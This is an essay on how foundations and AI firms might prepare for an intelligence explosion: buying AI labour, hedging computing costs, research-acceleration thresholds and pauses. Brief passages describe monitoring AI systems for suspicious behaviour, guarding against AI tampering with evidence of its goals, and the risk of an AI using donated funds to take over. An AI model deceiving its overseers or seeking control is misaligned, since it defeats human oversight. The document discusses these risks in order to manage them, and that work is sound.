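Cotra bets that good models will still be on sale when crunch time begins. She expected the leading firms to be within about a month of each other, so any firm that held back its best product would lose revenue to rivals and have to explain this to its investors. She is much less sure that good models will stay on sale later, because a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability when progress accelerates. If capability doubles once a year, a firm two months ahead of its rival is about 12% more capable. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes the firm twice as capable. A firm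 that far ahead could release products just good enough to beat its rivals' and keep its better ones secret.

Access has already become harder. At its launch in June 2026, Resolution wrote that some of the most advanced models would not be widely available for significant periods after firms developed them. It expected firms to demand strong security from any outside group that wanted access, and thought firms might not always be free to decide who got it. The security demands were one of Resolution's reasons for being large, since a big organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. A foundation should therefore arrange access and pay for security well before crunch time, because by then money alone may not be enough to get access.

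### Hedging against a rise in the price of computing

A foundation can protect itself against high prices by owning assets that gain value when computing does. Cotra suggests shares in Nvidia, the chip designer, or in other companies whose value depends on AI. A more extreme option is to own processors, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back at crunch time.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and puts half of it into AI shares. If the shares and computing prices both triple, the shares are worth $15 billion and the whole fund $20 billion, which buys as much computing as $6.7 billion would today. A fund with no AI shares would still have $10 billion and could buy only half as much computing. But if there is no explosion and the shares halve in value, the fund with AI shares is left with $7.5 billion.

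More generally, if *h* is the fraction of the fund in AI shares, *s* the factor by which the shares change in value and *c* the factor by which computing prices change, then

computing the fund can buy = $10 billion × (1 − *h* + *h* × *s*) / *c*,

measured at today's prices. The table applies this to four cases. In the last two there is no explosion and computing prices stay the same.

| What happens | No AI shares | Half in AI shares | All in AI shares |
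|---|---|---|---|
| Shares triple, computing prices triple | $3.3bn | $6.7bn | $10bn |
| Shares triple, computing prices rise tenfold | $1bn | $2bn | $3bn |
| Shares halve | $10bn | $7.5bn | $5bn |
| Shares fall by 80% | $10bn | $6bn | $2bn |

The hedge can fall short. In the second row, the fund with half its money in AI shares buys twice as much as the unhedged fund, but only a fifth of what it could buy today. Share prices may not keep up with computing prices if, for instance, investors fear that a government will take control of the firms. Owning processors avoids this risk because the foundation has the computing whatever the market price. The foundation would still need a deal with an AI firm to run the latest models on them, and processors lose value as better ones come out.

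A crash is a serious possibility. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI firms were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One said that Claude put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would also be worth much less then. That makes sense for a foundation that works only on AI risk, but one that also pays for malaria treatment would need the money just as much after a crash.

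Many donors' wealth already depends heavily on AI shares. Chen suspects this is true of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both large funders of AI safety. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A foundation should count the AI shares its donors own before it buys more, or it may have a much larger bet on AI than its own accounts show.

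### The fear of spending $10 billion for nothing

Cotra found Wiblin's fear of wasting $10 billion on a false alarm entirely plausible, and added that Open Philanthropy's procedures would hinder the spending even without that fear.

At the time, a fairly junior staff member would usually find a grant opportunity and persuade a manager, who would persuade someone more senior, and so on through two to four layers. This works when each grant is a small part of the budget. But nobody would want a junior employee to decide whether to put a billion dollars into one kind of automated research, and Cotra did not know what a better process would look like.

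Coefficient Giving has since cut the number of approvals, and its $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Even at $160 million each, spending $10 billion would take 63 grants, or more than two a week for six months. So a foundation would probably have to buy AI labour in bulk and share it among its grantees.

Cotra also worried that a foundation's staff might have no feel for what AI can do. If AI had already taken over much of their own work, they would know from experience how useful it was, and 1,000 AI workers might be helping a team that had 45 people at the time. But AI could be superb at safety research and still make bad mistakes in grantmaking. The staff would then be doing most of their work themselves just when they should be spending billions on AI. Coefficient Giving has made some progress on this. Damon Binder, a biosecurity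 researcher who runs teams of AI agents, estimates that he works five to ten times faster than before, but most of the staff were only starting to explore how to build AI fully into their work.

Wiblin's fear is strongest if the foundation has to spend the whole $10 billion at once. It could instead spend $150 million in the first month and double the amount every month, which would use up nearly all the money in six months. If the signs faded after two months, it would have spent only $450 million. Some of what it had bought would still be useful, since a patched power grid is safer whether or not an explosion follows. But if humans lost control of AI after four months, more than three-quarters of the money would be unspent. Spending in stages also becomes harder if firms sell computing only on long contracts, or if the price rises every month.

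### What to do before crunch time

Cotra mainly advises a foundation to keep testing how well AI can do the work it and its grantees do now. The results will differ between a laboratory that runs experiments and a group that writes policy proposals, so she would track each kind of work separately. When AI starts to get good at one kind, the foundation should be ready to spend much more on that work. She also suggests moving some grants towards work that is easier to automate.

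She would record spending on AI labour separately from other grants, so staff could see whether its share was rising as fast as AI was improving. Suppose computing is 5% of a foundation's spending today and should be 60% by crunch time (again, invented numbers). If crunch time is six years away, the share has to grow by about half each year. If it is two years away, the share has to multiply by about three and a half each year, and a foundation that has barely started may not manage that. Raising the share gradually would also give staff practice and make the final jump smaller.

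Meanwhile, people should do the things AI will be least able to speed up. Cotra's examples include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and making the idea of an agreement between the United States and China familiar enough that leaders would consider it in a crisis. AI might work out the details quickly, but officials from both countries would still have to meet, argue over the agreement and accept it.

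Coefficient Giving has begun some of this preparation. It encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and a team under Claire Zabel works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The $10 million grant Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

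### How much to hold back

A foundation could follow all of Cotra's advice and still spend most of its money before crunch time. MacAskill would save far more. He and Davidson argue that AI investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value, and that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the explosion rather than before it. Writing for the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) reported in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommended 30–50%. Spread from August 2026, when the reply appeared, to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year, well below Cook and Corlouer's minimum of 5%, and Carol N's is about 9–15% a year.

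Carol N's main argument is that other donors will get richer too. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of a year's funding. If they wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, but AI shares have also turned other donors' $100 billion a year into $1 trillion, they provide only 1%. The $100 billion may be too high. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the new money at $40 billion a year. The donor's share would then be about 2.4%, which hardly changes the argument.

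This argument assumes that a donation's value is proportional to its share of all giving. That is plausible for small charities, where the best opportunities run out quickly. It is less plausible for AI labour, because a foundation that buys computing competes mainly with AI firms and their customers. But high investment returns do not guarantee that saving pays off. If AI shares and computing prices both rise tenfold, a fund entirely in AI shares can buy only as much computing as before. Saving is then better only if each hour of computing does much more useful work than it does now.

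It would also have to be enough of an improvement to make up for the chance that the plan fails. Suppose four conditions each have a 70% chance of holding: the response time is long enough, the AI has the right skills, it does the work honestly, and firms will sell it at an affordable price. If these chances are independent, all four conditions hold only 24% of the time. A dollar in reserve would then have to do more than four times as much good at crunch time as a dollar spent today. That is possible if AI labour is as useful as Cotra hopes, but the risk of failure is a reason not to put the whole endowment into the plan.

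The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects MacAskill's advice altogether. In a passage quoted under Carol N's post, he argues that by the time donors spend their savings, either humanity will have lost or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. He also objects that investing in AI may speed up what the donor is worried about. Carol N traces part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so a donor could still influence a great deal. Someone who cares mostly about survival has less reason to wait.

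Carol N also objects to MacAskill's suggestion that a foundation could eventually hand its work to a trustworthy AI. If donors wait until AI can replace people completely and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars, they may be helping it take over. This is a good reason to start using AI labour earlier, while people can still judge the results.

The two sides give different percentages, but they agree on a good deal. MacAskill would still spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year now, and he thinks the best grants may be those that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Carol N replies that most good grants do this anyway, because organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust. MacAskill and Davidson also accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and that people who save for a long time may come to care about different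 things. They suggest that donors could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, likewise argues that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to others.

### A $160 million grant in 2026

The nearest thing to Cotra's plan so far is Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution in July 2026. Alexander Berger called it Coefficient Giving's biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Resolution will get $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. It plans to pay for both AI models that help with mathematical reasoning and processors to run small and medium-sized experiments. By comparison, projects in the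 UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI, which helps fund the Alignment Project.

The grant is only 1.6% of Wiblin's $10 billion, and a good part of it will go to researchers' salaries. But Resolution said at its launch that it would prepare to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if it could show that AI was successfully exploring many lines of research at once. A funder could then judge whether to pay a billion dollars by looking at the work, without having to decide whether an intelligence explosion was under way or crunch time had begun.

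### What firms would do with their own AI labour

Even $10 billion might buy much less AI labour than the leading firms will have, so a great deal depends on how they use theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe. When Wiblin asked how this was most likely to fail, Cotra said that firms would probably not redirect enough of their AI labour to safety, rather than naming misaligned AI or a lack of good ideas. According to Wiblin, none of them had committed to a particular share. Cotra's guess of 100 AI workers on safety out of 100,000 would be 0.1%.

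A firm would have other attractive uses for AI labour. It could make products to sell, or build a lead large enough to give it power over governments. Even a well-meaning firm might argue about what to do until it was too late to act. Cotra thinks any plan that needs a large company to change course suddenly is in trouble.

A foundation's reserve could be most useful when AI firms are competing closely, because rivalry can keep them from doing enough safety work themselves while pushing them to keep selling good models to outsiders. A firm far ahead of its rivals can do more for safety, but it can also stop selling to outsiders. If it did, a reserve would be worth little, and the outcome would depend on how that firm chose to use its own systems.

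Wiblin suggested that firms could all agree to devote, say, half of their computing to safety, so that none fell behind the others. Cotra expected this to break competition law. A legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. She would prefer firms to gradually raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety as their systems improve, ideally on a schedule. She also wants them to report how they divide staff time, AI labour and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) between safety and building more capable AI.

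## Fix thresholds in advance, and slow down when they are crossed

A firm could avoid a sudden change of course by promising, while little was at stake, what it would do at each threshold. If its managers waited for the evidence before deciding what to do, they would be judging a model that had taken months to train, with customers waiting and rivals close behind. They would all have a reason to interpret ambiguous results in the model's favour.

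Such a promise also requires little of the firm if the evidence never comes. People who put the chance of an explosion at 2% and people who put it at 50% can agree to the same promise, since the sceptics expect the firm will almost never have to keep it. The firm still has to keep measuring, however, and some of the promised steps, such as security good enough to stop a government's hackers, take so long that work on them must begin well before the firm reaches the threshold.

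In the earlier example, a false alarm loses 1, a late start loses 9 and the chance of an explosion is 20%, so acting at once has an expected loss of 0.8 and waiting 1.8. Suppose the firm instead acts only if it reaches a threshold, which it would do in 80% of the cases where an explosion is coming and in 10% of the cases where none is. Missed explosions then contribute 0.2 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.36 and false alarms 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, for a total of 0.44, which is much better than either acting at once or waiting. But if the firm reaches the threshold so late that its steps prevent only half the harm, it loses another 0.2 × 0.8 × 4.5 = 0.72. The total is then 1.16, which is worse than the 0.8 from acting at once.

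### What counts as crossing the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. A firm can meet its threshold for automated AI research in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which Anthropic sets several conditions:

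- It observes, or expects, capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, or the best rate it sustained over at least three model generations without such help.
- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

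In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing and the efficiency of algorithms, which together make training 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. If computing still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

The researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of discovery on the same hardware takes about nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and she guesses that sustaining the doubled rate today takes roughly a tenfold speed-up. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally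 report a figure of about 12. If she is roughly right, a firm reaches this threshold only when its researchers are already doing about ten days' work each day.

In February 2026 Anthropic described its threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic made clear that it meant doubling progress itself, which would come much later, and said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. A year earlier, it had split its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. The current policy has no such lower level, only a remark that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible.

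OpenAI set comparable thresholds in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as did Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for full automation | What the firm says it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress at double the baseline rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost | Carry out plans for security, monitoring and testing, and publish the results |
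| OpenAI, April 2025 | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Tighten security at the lower level; halt development at the higher one until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of AI has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Raise security, and make a case for safety before large-scale use, including inside the firm |

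OpenAI's upper threshold has the strictest consequence in the table, but the evidence for it could come very late. If a firm works at five times its 2024 pace and waits three months to be sure the pace will last, it has made 15 months of progress by the time it halts. The lower threshold should come much earlier, but reaching it does not oblige OpenAI to slow down. Google DeepMind's wording has become less exact. In 2024 it gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of what would count, but it now uses "substantially", which leaves the firm to decide.

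### From a condition to a plan

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more than the definitions of the thresholds. Under Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that had passed a capability threshold could be used only once the company had the matching safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

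Anthropic's own plan at the threshold for automated research includes ambitious security projects and what it calls "eyes on everything", which means logging all critical work on AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic would also probe its models for dangerous tendencies, and try to outperform the outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the commitment as one to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments.

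Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. A developer should argue convincingly that nobody could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, including attackers backed by a leading state and its own insiders, even the chief executive. It should also show that the models themselves have no dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

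Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious argument, but accepting it removes much of the point of a threshold. A promise made in advance is supposed to hold even when it becomes hard to keep, and competition is the most likely reason it would.

Anthropic still promises to slow down in one case. If it has developed a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong safety argument it recommends to the industry. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the leading firms are about a month apart, as Cotra expected, the promise may never apply.

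### Anthropic's year at the threshold

Anthropic's threshold has been tested unusually thoroughly. In February 2026, in its last decision under the old policy, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, which was fully automating entry-level work. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In a risk report the same month, it argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

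METR reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought had too few respondents, crude questions and a framing that could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked that AI might speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's argument alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research since its release. That is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had to decide on the release before most of that evidence existed.

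By August, Anthropic was saying in a public report that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR had access to the private report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

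On November 5 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. METR did not claim that the models had probably crossed the threshold, and most of the relevant researchers, both at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not done so by July.

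The next day, Cotra went further and concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's wording that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR, but she was giving her own view and had not seen the unredacted report. She and the review disagree partly because she was looking at the year to October 2026, while the review concerned models from July. The evidence also allows for both readings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3, with 2 near the middle.

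Anthropic's own position moved quickly over the same two weeks. It was about to sell shares to the public, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the changes through three versions of its prospectus:

- On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
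- On November 10 it said that it had determined that the threshold was met.

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the firm's research is heading. He found no announcement of the determination outside the prospectus. The firm may have made its plainest statement there because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

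Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the threshold has been met, but Cotra relied on progress that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on a forecast. A forecast has the big advantage of giving earlier warning, because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders have no way to check Anthropic's forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it will be true of most good evidence about an explosion, since a full account of why research has sped up would also show other developers how to speed up their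 own.

The delay in declaring a threshold met matters as much as the verdict itself. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, it took another 118 days to say so. An organisation with six months to respond would have lost nearly two-thirds of that time. A foundation that had decided to release its reserve when Anthropic declared the threshold met would have started in mid-November. Because the declaration appeared in an amendment to a share prospectus, the foundation would also have needed someone on its staff to be reading those amendments.

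It also seems odd for so much to depend on whether the speed-up is 1.97 or 2, when the danger is practically the same and nobody can measure the difference. A firm just below a single threshold can still report that it has not crossed it. Several smaller steps would make each judgement less important. For example, a firm could raise the share of its AI labour that works on safety at speed-ups of 1.25, 1.5 and 2, and start delaying new models at 1.75. An error of 0.1 would then make one step happen earlier or later, and the firm would have some practice before the largest step.

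### What Anthropic did next

On November 10 Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy did not require it to stop anything. A risk report that covers a model past the threshold needs an outside review if the published version leaves out important information, but METR was already doing such reviews. Even that requirement may not apply until a later model, because Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 itself has passed the threshold.

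Anthropic took larger steps on November 30. It delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as the first towards rules he wants for the whole industry. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold influenced the steps. It may have made it easier for him to take a decision he already wanted to take.

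The pause on general release slows an explosion less than its name suggests, because the firm can keep using its internal models to improve its AI. Meanwhile, outsiders fall further behind what the firm's own researchers can use. The pause does reduce the risk that criminals misuse a new model, but it also stops any foundation that had saved money for AI labour from buying that model's labour.

The 14-day wait before a new model can be used to improve later ones targets the feedback loop of AI improving AI. It applies only to capabilities research using models that advance the frontier, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research immediately.

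Suppose a firm finishes a new generation every 90 days and the wait delays the next one by the full 14 days. Each cycle then takes 104 days, so the firm develops models about 13% more slowly. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model can carry on with the work. The wait matters more as research speeds up. If a firm could otherwise produce a generation in 14 days, the wait would halve its pace. However fast research became, a chain of models in which each helps build the next could grow by at most about 26 models a year. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and that would allow only four to six a year. The rule does not limit how much better each model is than the last, so a firm could respond by making fewer, larger jumps.

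In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. The longer waits that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, which would at least give a foundation or a government time to do something. Anthropic calls its own version an experiment and a small first step, and its main value may be in showing other firms whether such a rule is workable.

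### Rules that outsiders could check

With a voluntary threshold, the same firm sets the limit, measures whether it has been crossed and decides what to do next. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. However, the board and an independent trust see the risk report, and they must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how the firm compares with its competitors.

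Chan and colleagues want others to have a much larger role. Their proposals from September 2026 carry some weight because the people behind them include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who help run firms that the proposed limits would apply to.

The first step would be to make AI firms' research visible to outsiders. Auditors would work inside the firms, which would have to report how far they had automated AI research, how fast their AI was improving, how they divided their research spending, and whether AI systems played a part in high-stakes research decisions. These reports would shorten the delay between when a firm notices an acceleration and when everyone else hears about it. Some delay would remain because firms can themselves be late to notice an acceleration, as Anthropic says it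 has been.

Their other proposals are ways to act on this information. Developers would have to meet concrete safety requirements before continuing, and there would be a limit on how fast capabilities could grow. Supervisors would monitor the most consequential experiments and be able to shut them down. AI research would take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Countries would share information about incidents and develop ways to verify an agreement to slow down before they needed one.

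Some of these would be much easier to enforce than others. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow depends on the same contested estimates as Anthropic's threshold, and a firm measured at 1.97 would dispute the result. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor needs to know when training ended and what the model did in the following weeks, which a firm's logs should show. An off switch for experiments doesn't depend on an estimate, but somebody must be willing to use it on incomplete evidence. Thresholds fixed in advance could help here too, because an official has less to justify when halting an experiment at an agreed point than when acting on a hunch.

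Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's principles for legislation include several of the same ideas. METR's assessment gives some idea of what such access can achieve. According to Brinsa, between August 12 and October 29 METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which supporting evidence was released. An auditor with a legal right to report to a regulator would be in a stronger position, even if the public still saw only a summary.

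### Early or late in the transition

Someone who accepts that firms should slow down still has to decide when, because a month of delay is more valuable at some stages than at others. A delay at the last stage gives researchers more time with the system they are worried about, whereas today's systems may differ a lot from it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this difference to argue that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considered only the interests of people alive now. They will all die without some great advance in medicine, so he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people have about 40 years left on average, and a good outcome would give them about 1,400, going ahead raises their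 life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even then, a pause of a few months at the end would be well worth it if the work done in that time cut the risk by several percentage points.

The argument depends heavily on whose lives count. If future generations count too, a catastrophe destroys far more than the lives of people now alive, and even a small reduction in risk can justify a long delay. The argument also depends on being able to stop at the right point. When AI does AI research, a firm can set off an intelligence explosion by using a model internally, so a pause before public release would be too late. The firm would have to withhold its best model from its own researchers just when it could help them most. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

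Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for stopping much sooner. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

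The main disagreement is about how quickly safety work produces results. If most of the remaining problems can be solved with a few months' work on the finished system, Bostrom's short pause near the end is enough, and stopping now uses up goodwill that firms will need later. If they require a series of insights over many years, a short pause achieves little and the slowdown has to begin early. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. A firm might hedge by slowing a little now and preparing for a longer stop later, which would also let it find out whether it can stop at all.

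### Whether one firm can slow down alone

One objection is that a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead to a rival that may be less careful. A six-week delay would turn a one-month lead into a two-week deficit, which could grow into a large gap in capability when progress is accelerating. The world might be no safer either, because the explosion would begin somewhere else.

A firm's break-even point is much lower if the other leading firms slow down too. Suppose again that a false alarm loses a firm 1, and that a late start loses 9 if everyone could have slowed down in time. If a firm slowing down alone could prevent only a tenth of that harm, its break-even point is again about 53%. If all the leading firms slow down together, L is 9 and C, the loss from a false alarm, may fall to perhaps 0.3 because none of them loses its place, so the break-even point is about 3%. These numbers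 are invented, but an agreement between firms could easily matter more than another year of evidence about whether an explosion is coming.

A firm can still have some influence on others by going first, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says that when people joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies soon became more interested in the practice. He is describing his own firm's strategy, so we should treat the story with some caution. It is also more plausible for practices that are easy to copy. A firm gives up little by giving an evaluator access, compared with letting a rival overtake it, and a reputation for safety might not make up for losing the lead.

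Conditional promises are a better answer to the problem. A firm can promise to slow down if its rivals do, so it gives up almost nothing if they refuse. Anthropic has adopted some commitments of this kind, meant for cases where it can be confident that other developers are following its recommendations for the industry. But conditions can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its own, within limits, if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. If every firm reserves that right, a single careless firm can give all the others grounds to relax their safeguards.

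Conditional promises work only if each firm knows what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions hold. Inspectors would have to confirm that a rival had stopped a training run, or kept a new model out of its research for 60 days, without revealing how the model works. Countries face the same difficulty. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that the world needs a slowdown far longer than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable.

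A foundation can fund the design of such methods early, but the firms would have to rehearse them before anyone crossed the next threshold, because a method that takes six months to negotiate is useless in an explosion that lasts three months.

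## Wait, because the early signs probably mislead

Spending now, saving for crunch time and setting thresholds are all ways to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but some people who follow AI research closely think one is too unlikely to justify spending large sums or giving up a lead. They don't deny that AI is improving fast. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the view they reject into three claims: AI will soon do most AI research and greatly speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The main sceptics differ in which of these claims they doubt.

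### A feedback loop too weak to run away

Ramez Naam doubts that faster research will lead to runaway progress. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, calls today's systems superintelligent at some narrow tasks, and expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimated in September 2026 that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

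Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research, and the faster research produces a further improvement *x* times as large. If *x* is 1 or more, the loop keeps going by itself. Naam estimates that *x* is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement of 10 units then leads to another of 1 or 2 units, then to one of 0.1 to 0.4, and the whole chain adds up to between 11 and 12.5. AI does speed up progress, but the effect fades, so people have to keep adding money and hardware to sustain it. This simplifies Naam's model, which appears to come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, according to METR (2026).

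Naam expects several obstacles to keep the loop weak. One is that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark, so it leaves out much of a researcher's messy daily work. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than he had expected from their coding scores.

Another reason to wait is that a huge increase in AI activity can produce only a small increase in useful work. OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7% more for each doubling of tokens. This comparison may understate AI's contribution, because experiments also need computing hardware, which did not grow 124-fold, and AI may help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more of them.

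Each further advance also takes more resources, because longer training and longer thinking bring steeply diminishing returns and new ideas become harder to find. A firm may therefore need better AI just to maintain its pace. Naam points out that Anthropic itself has described more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current rate of progress.

A firm with one good AI researcher could run a million copies of it. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reviews experiments in which extra agents got through work faster but helped much less with harder problems, and sometimes the gains may have stopped altogether. Similarly, a hundred people can search a library much faster than one, but they may be no better at proving a theorem that none of them understands.

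Naam says he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he ended his October post with measures to track. His reasons also imply some fairly clear tests. If he is wrong, agents inside AI firms should start to finish long research tasks reliably, large teams of agents should make repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and useful results should rise nearly as fast as the use of AI. Most importantly, progress should keep speeding up even when spending on hardware does not.

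### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a large jump in capability would change the world quickly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also calls "normal" although both transformed economies. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to AI code editors. These let individuals make simple apps, which may eventually lead to software tailored to each person.

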